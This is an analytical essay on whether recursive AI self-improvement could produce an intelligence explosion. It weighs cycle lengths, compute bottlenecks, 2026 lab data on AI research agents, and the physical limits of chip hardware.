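If no cycle can be shorter than a month, there is no singularity, but speed still rises about 4,000-fold a year. Showing that growth isn't singular is therefore little comfort. The length of the shortest cycle matters much more, because after six years speed is about four million times higher with a one-month limit than with a six-month limit.

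Ord thinks that generation times almost certainly have a minimum. An AI system might redesign its scaffold, the program that connects it to tools, in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Finding a better way to train a model takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* likewise predicts the shortest delays in software and the longest in chip production, where companies have to build new factories.

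Ord considers it quite plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. Progress would be exponential while people do all the research. It would speed up as AI shortens the research cycle, then settle into a much faster exponential once the cycle can't get any shorter. It would then level off as the system approaches some limit, which might be far below the best possible intelligence if it came from the training data or the type of algorithm.

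Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also finds that the length of the cycle limits how fast improvements can build on one another. He borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where an infection spreads if each patient infects more than one other person. His version compares the extra research an improvement makes possible with the rate at which research gets harder. In Jones's model it equals λ/β if the whole improvement reaches the next system. If the number is 2 and the cycle lasts six months, the effect of a small extra improvement can at most double every six months, no matter how many chips or researchers a company adds.

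More chips and researchers can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so rapid progress isn't evidence that AI is driving its own improvement. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and fall below 1 again as the remaining problems get harder. A single company's figures may be misleading because companies learn from one another. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gains 0.4 from the other's. Neither would keep accelerating alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

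Early data would also be weak evidence of how the process ends. Suppose a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Ord points out that this pattern could continue forever without a singularity, even though rising percentages always lead to one in the simple growth equation. Whether growth becomes singular depends on what happens at levels nobody has reached, so a measured r above 1 is only limited evidence for an explosion, and a value below 1 only limited evidence against one. Ord says in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion, though he finds one credible.

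### Does the answer depend on the scale?

Suppose a chess program starts out equal to a fixed opponent and gains 50 points a year on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so each 50 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.33. Ignoring draws, the program's progress looks like this:

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Games won |
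|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 250 | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |
| 10 | 500 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 316 to 1 | 99.7% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the Elo rating grows linearly, the odds grow exponentially by a third each year, and the percentage of games won rises more and more slowly. The value of r in the growth equation therefore depends on the measure used. It is 0 for the Elo rating and 1 for the odds. Walsh raised this problem for singularity arguments in 2016, according to the *AGI Safety Literature Review*.

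This weakens the last of Thorstad's arguments, that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each area, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly. Thorstad invites defenders to supply measures that show exponential gains, and thinks nobody has. But the odds of winning are such a measure for chess and Go, because Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent.

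Defenders still need a reason to prefer the odds. A program that wins 316 games for each one it loses isn't obviously 316 times better at anything useful. Thorstad also asks defenders to explain how their measure of intelligence connects to the ability to design AI, and changing the scale doesn't explain that. Effective compute is a better measure in this respect, because its unit is roughly one researcher's worth of work, which is the quantity used in Jones's equation.

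The value of r depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. So does whether progress is exponential, whether returns are diminishing, and whether one system is a thousand times more intelligent than another. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating the equivalent of r from benchmark results, and claim that the estimate stays the same if someone stretches the scales of the individual tests. The chess example shows that this can't be true in general.

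Other conclusions stay the same after any stretching that keeps the order, such as which of two systems ranks higher and when a system first beats the best human player. Growth that is singular on one measure is also singular on the other, provided that both can rise without limit. In the example with r = 1.5, A reaches 16 after a year and a half, 400 after 1.9 years and infinity after two. Its natural logarithm is only 2.8 and 6.0 at the first two of those times, but it also becomes infinite after exactly two years. Ord concludes that researchers looking for singular growth don't have to choose between a measure and its logarithm.

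They do have to be careful when one measure has a maximum and the other doesn't. A system might make four mistakes in every 100 hours of work, and one fewer each year. Its average time between mistakes would be 25 hours at first, then 33, 50 and 100, and after four years it would be infinite. That infinity means only that the system has stopped making that kind of mistake. Ord compares it with the apparent infinity at a black hole's outer boundary in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations. Physicists took decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates.

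The length of task that an AI system can complete, a popular measure from the testing organization METR, behaves similarly. Most of METR's tasks are routine professional computer work, so an infinite result would mean that a system could do such work for any length of time without failing. The system might still be unable to learn from a few examples or come up with original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing. Ord also doubts that growth in this measure would shorten the generation time, because it measures how long a system can keep working rather than how fast it works.

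Effective compute could also rise without limit while important abilities lag. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord thinks that even with unlimited effective compute, today's methods might not produce a system that does well on tasks with no clear way to grade the results.

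## Would scarce computing power stop a software-only explosion?

A *software-only explosion* would be driven by better algorithms alone, on roughly the chips that already exist. The equations for an intelligence explosion usually multiply the number of researchers and leave the stock of chips unchanged. Critics object that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Testing a new training method requires training some models with it, which takes chips. If a lab suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

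Experiments already seem to take most of the computing that goes into AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs the other 10%. AI systems that do research make the shortage worse in one respect, because they run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

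Tom Davidson, who has worked on several of the growth models, doubts that chips would be a hard limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe how extra thinking might replace some experiments. Researchers with more time could design each experiment more carefully, choose better ones, and use small trials to improve the large ones. Sceptics answer that someone must eventually test the ideas at a scale that uses a lot of computing power. Both sides accept that thinking can replace some experiments, but they disagree about how many.

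### How far can thinking replace experiments?

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of computing. A lab that wants the most research for its money will then use four times as much computing per researcher as before if σ is 2, but only about 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5, because computing is then a poor replacement for people.

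If computing K and research labour L both start at 1 and matter equally at the start, the usual formula for the total research effort is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Keep K at 1 and multiply L by 100. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and research effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 1.98. Even infinitely many researchers could not raise it above 2. When σ is 2, ρ is 0.5, and effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30, with no ceiling. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.)

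| Elasticity | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 2.94 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30 | no ceiling |

Economists call the two inputs *complements* when the elasticity is below 1 and *substitutes* when it is above 1. Only complements put a ceiling on research effort, so the debate tends to be about whether the elasticity is above or below 1. But showing that chips would prevent an explosion requires a value well below 1, because even an elasticity of 0.9 has a ceiling of 512, which would allow an enormous speed-up before chips stopped it.

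The question is hard to answer from experience. In the first column, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at an elasticity of 2. That difference would be hard to detect in a real lab, yet the two elasticities imply very different results for a hundredfold increase.

The elasticity also changes r, the exponent in the growth equation, which has to exceed 1 for singular growth. In the earlier example, λ (the effect of adding researchers) was 0.8 and β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) was 0.5. If labour and computing are substitutes, r approaches 1.3 as labour grows, the value it would have if research needed no experiments. At an elasticity of exactly 1, with equal shares, half the benefit of extra labour disappears and r is 0.9. If labour and computing are complements, r eventually falls to 0.5, because research effort stops rising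 while ideas keep getting harder to find.

Whitfill and Wu derive the general version of this result. If computing power and research labor are complements, a software-only explosion requires ideas to get *easier* to find as algorithms improve. A fixed team of humans could then set one off without any help from AI, which they consider fairly implausible. But their condition concerns long-run growth. If the ceiling is high, research could accelerate for a long time before reaching it.

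### One set of data, two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of four labs: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If the labs responded by using a lot more computing per employee, that suggests computing and labour are substitutes. From 27 yearly observations, they got an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, and with equal shares, a hundred times the labour would give about 35 times the research effort.

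Researchers working on the newest models may need experiments nearly as large as those models, which have grown very quickly. A second version of the estimate therefore changes one assumption and counts how many near-frontier experiments a lab can afford, instead of counting computing power. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though the price of computing fell. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

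The choice between the two versions depends on how much researchers can learn from small models. If an experiment a thousandth of the size gives a reliable answer, a lab can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-sized experiment. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this doesn't affect whether an explosion happens. A growing advantage could, because AI systems that got steadily better at predicting large models from small ones would in effect get more experiments from the same chips. More efficient algorithms alone wouldn't have this effect in their second version, because they make each experiment more informative but also improve the frontier model, so the lab still can't run any more experiments at the frontier.

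The data are too weak to support firm conclusions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much computing as its final training runs. Because only changes over time affect the elasticity, using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did.

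This assumption is especially problematic for the second version. If research computing is always a third of training computing, the number of frontier experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The calculation then depends on whether labs with a given amount of training computing employed fewer people when people were relatively expensive, which they did not. This could mean that the labs needed everyone they had, or that well-funded, competing companies hired whoever they could get.

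The first version is uncertain too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing below 1. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, which overstates the similarity, although the ceiling at 0.89 would still be in the hundreds. Almost all the labour in their sample was human, and software researchers might waste more or less computing than people do.

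### Do better algorithms need bigger training runs?

Chips could limit an explosion in a second way, even if experiments used no computing power. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by measuring how much models improved, subtracting the improvement expected from extra computing, and attributing the rest to algorithms. This method assumes that a better algorithm is equally useful at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that Hans Gundlach and colleagues found larger gains at larger scale. In the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, better algorithms cut the computing needed each year by a factor of about 1.5 at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier.

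Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what this could mean with a deliberately extreme formula, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing for the training run:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Suppose T stays at 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A above 100 adds nothing because the training run is too small to benefit. Brilliant AI researchers could keep inventing better algorithms, but those algorithms would need more computing power than anyone had.

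But the historical pattern may reflect what researchers were trying to do. Labs expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for methods that would work well on more chips. They had little reason to look for methods that suit a fixed budget, though academics with small budgets do. Cunningham and colleagues think a lab that couldn't get more chips, or an AI system told to improve itself on the chips it had, might find algorithms that made ever better use of small training runs. Their prediction is reasonable, but it concerns a kind of research that the leading labs have not had to do.

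Anthropic's record is evidence against the idea that progress depends on ever-larger training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had typically guessed too high. Yet Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true if labs find better algorithms by running many experiments. In that case, Anthropic's figures weaken the argument that scarce computing power would stop an explosion by limiting training runs, but not the argument that it would do so by limiting experiments.

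The supply of chips can grow, because more capable models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues observe that this loop is already running at individual companies, though they expect it to be slower than the software loop. It could still sustain an acceleration that software alone would not. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and larger investments together multiply total computing power by nearly four each year, compared with roughly three for better algorithms.

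### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know the elasticity by asking what happens to research when AI gets slightly better, whatever the reason. They measure improvement in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

The calculation uses a period in which algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research both roughly tripled each year, so it assumes that 10% more research effort eventually leads to 10% more efficiency. A model gains about one point for every 15% increase in effective compute. The result then depends on how much more research a lab can do when its AI gains a point. If the increase is at least 15%, each gain leads to another at least as large, and progress accelerates even with no more people or chips. If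 it is less, the effect of each gain fades.

Nobody has measured that last number properly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues used the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A gain of 9% a point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points, so the return was at most about 9% a point, below the threshold. Reaching 15% would have required the engineers to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineers don't reduce the time spent waiting for chips.

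This calculation is useful because it identifies what to measure, but its result depends heavily on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research inputs still tripling, that would cut the threshold to about 7%, and the engineers' 9% would exceed it. Kaplan's remark also suggests a lower threshold, because if outsiders have overestimated how much computing went into recent models, they have probably credited too little of the improvement to algorithms. However, technical workers in METR's survey estimated their gains at only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

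The return is also unlikely to stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But passing the threshold once would not guarantee that the acceleration lasts. They describe a *growth spurt*, which happens when AI improves only part of the process. Suppose a training run spends 50 hours on each of two kinds of calculation, and AI keeps speeding up only the second. The run will still take at least 50 hours, so it can't become more than twice as fast unless AI also learns to improve the first kind.

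The loop also needs only the narrow skills that improve algorithms, such as optimizing code against a clear test, so AI's broad abilities in the wider economy could lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, though a narrow system might discover a general method, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples. A narrow explosion would fit the mathematics of the loop but fall short of what Good and Chalmers described.

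### What AI did in the labs in 2026

The labs have started to publish figures about their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's coding agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the humans. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August.

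That may show that extra labour produces extra experiments, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, and the company doesn't separate the two effects. It calls computing a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. One episode suggests that chips were scarce. In August, security restrictions cut the computing used for training experiments with OpenAI's strongest models, called Astra, by 59% in a week. Experiments with other models took up about 85% of the freed computing, so researchers evidently had other work waiting.

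A second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, followed in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main figures. OpenAI estimated how often agents finished a research task without human help:

| Task | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
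| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | – | 25% (August to October) |

Success at the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. But researchers choose the agents' tasks, and OpenAI cautioned that those choices may have changed, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. The gap between 79% and 25% matters more than the average. If every new algorithm needs several kinds of work before it reaches a finished model, the kind that agents do worst will limit the speed of progress. In September, high-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output, and people decided which ideas to pursue.

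OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing or 40% of its staff. If they value those two losses equally, 1% of computing is worth somewhat more to them than 1% of staff. This fits the critics' view that computing is valuable. However, the answers reflect the value of small changes, so an elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers of either 0.5 or 2 could produce them.

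Results on set problems are just as uneven. Cunningham and colleagues report, from recent system cards (the reports developers publish about new models), that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems but have low pass rates on complex debugging problems. They also cite *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), in which Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra found weaknesses in research taste and execution across four attempts at autonomous research.

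In a METR experiment, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists compete to train quickly. The agents found some improvements very cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding more, at a cost of around $2,500 in labour for each 1% gain. The agents' progress curve came from a single run, so it is a rough guide. Still, these agents had chips to experiment with and gained little from spending more on them. They seem to have lacked good ideas about what to try.

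A shortage of that kind is a limit on labour, which better models might remove. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, models this limit. In its model, research consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another, and more capable AI shrinks the share that only humans can do. The paper sets aside limits on experimental computing, so even if AI took over all of those tasks, the critics' objection about chips would remain.

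More access has not made outsiders much more certain. Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even people who saw all of that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

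### Forecasts that the loop will run

Some influential forecasts depend on rapid recursive self-improvement. According to Whitfill and Wu, *Situational Awareness* projected that it would produce superintelligence by the end of this decade, and *AI 2027* projected that it would do so by 2027. Cunningham and colleagues report that more recently, in May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

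The best evidence for such forecasts is that AI already contributes to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of how well Claude and human researchers make research decisions. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI's figures also show rapid progress, since by October agents could often do tasks they had failed in March. These results are a good reason to expect automated researchers sooner, but weaker evidence about what would come next. As Burtsev argued, rapid progress alone doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. He adds that only part of what a better AI could contribute survives the process of testing, training and approving a new model. If agents propose ten times as many changes but the lab only has the chips to test three times as many, most of the extra proposals go untested.

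Other forecasters have been more cautious. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which AI experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Forecasters with outstanding records gave it 8%. These estimates predate the progress of 2026 and would presumably be higher now.

### An experiment that would separate the two sides

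A lab could test the critics' claim directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental computing and comparing their progress, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. They admit that this would be expensive, and mention the cheaper options of using AI labour instead of human labour or asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

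The survey would probably not settle much. With equal shares for labour and chips, doubling the researchers should raise progress by a third if chips are a severe bottleneck (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5) and by just under half if they aren't (an elasticity of 2). Managers can't estimate progress accurately enough to tell these apart. A trial with AI labour could test a much larger difference by giving one group of teams ten times as many agents as the other. Both groups would have the same number of chips for experiments, and the agents would run on separate chips. The larger group's research effort would then be about 1.8 times the other's at an elasticity of 0.5, and more than four times at an elasticity of 2. The trial would have to measure progress by something like the computing needed to train a model to a fixed standard, since counts of experiments or lines of code can rise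 without any progress.

The trial would have to test the gains on large models as well as small ones. If methods that agents discovered in small experiments kept working at full size, a lab could get much more research out of the same chips. If they regularly failed at that size, the lab would still need frontier-sized experiments, and Whitfill and Wu found that extra labour achieved almost nothing in that case.

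Without a trial, outsiders would need to know how each lab divides its chips between final training runs, experiments and AI agents that do research, and how that division changes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate computing power and how much of their research is done by AI. A few years of such figures could show whether algorithms improve faster when the number of agents grows faster than the number of chips. So far both have been growing at once, so critics can attribute to chips the progress that supporters attribute to agents.

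## How far away are the physical limits of computing hardware?

Better algorithms still have to run on chips, which use energy, take up space and have to be manufactured. Critics often accuse proponents of a singularity of forgetting this and treating intelligence as pure thought. Sequoia Capital's *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, an investor's essay, mainly argues that any superintelligence would be subject to the physical limits of computation. Hardly anyone in the debate denies this, but people disagree about how far away the limits are and how quickly hardware can approach them.

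People often confuse three kinds of limit on computing hardware. The laws of physics set a ceiling that no computer can pass. Present chip technology has a much lower ceiling, which a different technology might raise. Factories, power stations and memory-chip plants take years to build, which can slow growth long before any design reaches its ceiling.

### What the laws of physics allow

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the lost disorder has to reappear in the surroundings as heat. The smallest possible amount is

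$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Ordinary chips erase information constantly. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so nobody can work out from a 0 which input the gate received.

*Landauer's principle* does not limit *reversible* computing, in which every step keeps enough information to run backwards. In principle, such a computer could use arbitrarily little energy per step. But it would have to work slowly and store many intermediate results, and nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

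Two other limits are so remote that they hardly matter. In 1962 Hans Bremermann used E = mc² and the quantum rule linking energy to frequency to conclude that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Any machine near *Bremermann's limit* would have to use its entire mass as energy, and would resemble a nuclear explosion. Assuming a current AI chip weighs a kilogram with its housing, it performs about 10¹⁶ simple operations a second, more than 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below the limit.

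The *Bekenstein bound*, which Jacob Bekenstein derived from the physics of black holes, limits how much information fits in a region of a given size and energy. A kilogram of matter in a sphere with a radius of ten centimetres can hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. Nvidia's Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, or about 2.3 × 10¹² bits.

The speed of light already limits computing hardware. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a signal needs at least a microsecond to cross a 300-metre data centre. A chip running at two gigahertz goes through 2,000 cycles in that time. Training a model requires a long series of steps, each of which depends on the one before, so delays add up. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* calls this the "latency wall" and lists it with power, chip manufacturing and data as a possible limit on training runs. Adding chips lets a computer do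 more at once, but it also spreads the computer out and makes it slower to coordinate. To a mind that thought a million times faster than a person, a signal travelling halfway round the Earth would seem to take more than 18 hours.

### A chip and a brain against the Landauer minimum

Landauer's principle gives a minimum energy to compare with what today's chips use. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that current chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, or 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. They assume that an operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, which erases 8 bits, and they round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At the minimum of 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit, each operation needs at least 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

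| | Energy per operation (joules) | Multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI chip | 10⁻¹³ | about 3 million |
| Human brain (rough estimate) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 700,000 |
| Landauer minimum, 10 bits erased | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1 |

Ten bits is a low estimate. A standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains several hundred logic gates, and if each gate erases a bit, the chip is only about 100,000 times above the minimum. That would shrink the gap by more than a tenth, measured in orders of magnitude, but it would still be very large.

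The brain runs on roughly 20 watts. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that a human lifetime of learning involves about 10²⁴ operations, or about 10¹⁵ a second over thirty years. That would make the brain about five times as efficient as the chip. But a signal between neurons isn't an 8-bit multiplication, and other published estimates of the brain's computing range from a hundred times lower to a hundred times higher, so the chip could easily be more efficient.

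*Scaling, Scarcity, and the Physical Reality of AI Progress*, a blog post, compares the brain's 20 watts with the gigawatts used by data centres, and suggests that scaling up AI may be hitting fundamental limits. But a data centre can serve millions of people at once. The brain's low power use is also better evidence that those limits are still far away. If 20 watts is enough for a human mind, then physics allows a gigawatt to power 50 million of them, and today's AI systems use energy far less efficiently than they could.

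### Are chips nearly as good as they can get?

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for getting AI models to run on less hardware, thinks present technology is very close to its limits. His essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) argues that people who expect superintelligence overlook that "computation is physical". A chip has to move data to where it does arithmetic, and shrinking transistors improves the efficiency of arithmetic much faster than that of moving data. Among the small memories next to a processor's cores, the larger ones are slower than the smallest, even though they use the same technology, because the data have further to travel. A manufacturer could fit far more arithmetic units onto a chip, but the memory couldn't supply data fast enough to keep them busy.

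Dettmers wrote that the performance per dollar of GPUs, the processors that train and run most AI models, "maxed out" around 2018. He wrote that later gains came from features that can be added only once, such as circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, faster memory, and number formats that shrank from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. He expected better arrangements of chips in racks to stop helping in 2026 or 2027, and thought the strategy of building ever-larger models had one or two years left. He thought a superintelligence could do little about this, because chips and the design of language models were already close to their physical optimum.

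His argument is stronger than a general appeal to physics because he specifies how far away the limit is, so it can be tested against evidence. Prices are the most direct test. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar, averaged over the AI chips sold each quarter, rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, after inflation. Performance here is the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't increase it. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but has roughly 200 times the performance. That is 37 times the performance per dollar, which also works out to about 49% a year.

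Hardware improves in spurts. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The slow period alone could have suggested that progress had ended. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that performance at a fixed length of 16 bits rose by 36% a year, and that shorter numbers and specialized circuits added more. Dettmers is therefore right that such features contributed to the gains, but wrong that they account for all of them.

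These figures have a weakness that favours him, because they use the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet, which assumes that data always arrive in time. Tests with real models are a better check, and some now exist for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) analyses early results from the cloud company CoreWeave for a rack of 72 Rubin chips running a language model. Per megawatt, the rack produced about twice as much text as the best Blackwell rack at ordinary speeds, and about four times as much when each user wanted very fast answers. Nvidia advertised a tenfold gain, but its baseline was an older Blackwell rack with year-old software. Rubin also costs more to own, so the gain per dollar is smaller. Even so, a doubling in one generation is hard to reconcile with the claim that hardware no longer improves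 meaningfully.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level AI software at the cloud company Together AI, wrote a direct reply to the argument. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he pointed out that major training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that chips running finished models often use less than 10%. He added that the models of the time had been trained on older hardware, so one couldn't judge from them what the newest chips would make possible.

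Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would give a fivefold gain, worth about four years of progress at 49% a year. This would be one of the one-off gains that Dettmers describes. He and Fu debated the issue on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers stressed how moving data limits performance and Fu stressed the performance that chips leave unused. Both can be right, because a chip waiting for data has unused performance. Better software can recover some of the loss by scheduling data movement well, but it can't shorten the distance to memory.

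Dettmers predicted that AI progress would plateau after one or two more years, and the first has passed without a plateau. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. Much of this rise came from better algorithms, so it is stronger evidence against his forecast for AI than against his account of chips.

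### Memory and the links between chips

Suppose a large language model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) take up 200 gigabytes, and the chip running it can read 8,000 gigabytes a second from its memory. The model writes one short piece of text at a time. If it uses all its parameters for each piece, the chip takes a fortieth of a second to read them, so one user can get at most 40 pieces a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. The chip can use each reading to serve many users, which raises the total output but not each user's speed.

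According to Ibarra and colleagues, Rubin's memory supplies data 2.8 times as fast as the memory in the best Blackwell chips, which would raise the limit in this example to 112 pieces a second. They doubt that the delay before data start to arrive has improved. Rubin can also store parameters in about 3.1 bits each, using 3-bit codes that point to entries in a table of eight values. This would shrink Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, from about 1,490 gigabytes to 1,090. But the chip still multiplies 8-bit numbers after it looks up the codes, so the new format saves memory but not arithmetic. Dettmers had predicted that further number formats would involve this kind of trade-off.

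Large models don't fit on one chip, so the links between chips matter as much as the memory. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* claims that Blackwell delivers up to 25 times the performance per watt of the previous generation, and attributes part of the gain to linking 72 chips closely instead of 8. A rack of 72 Rubin chips has about 21 terabytes of fast memory. Nesov notes in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that Google's Ironwood system links at least 256 chips with 50 terabytes, and thinks this could allow models with tens of trillions of parameters. Linking more chips will probably keep helping for some time, but larger groups need longer connections, so the gains should eventually shrink.

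### How much room is left?

Davidson and colleagues estimated how far each source of computing power could grow without regulation or other human constraints. They call their work a rough research note.

| Source | Possible increase | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, present technology | 200-fold | An estimate by Epoch AI |
| Chips, up to the Landauer minimum | about 3 million-fold | The comparison above |
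| Number of chips, energy from Earth | 300,000-fold | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold, and solar power multiplies energy supply by 3,000 |
| Number of chips, energy from space | a further billion-fold | Solar power captures the Sun's whole output |
| Software | about 10 trillion-fold | AI learns far more efficiently than people do |

The 200-fold figure is the relevant one for Dettmers. In 2024, leading chips were becoming 40% more energy-efficient each year (Rahman, 2024, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*). At that rate, present technology would improve 200-fold and reach its ceiling in about 16 years, and a successor would need about 44 years to reach the Landauer minimum. AI might shorten these times, but practical technology may not get close to the minimum.

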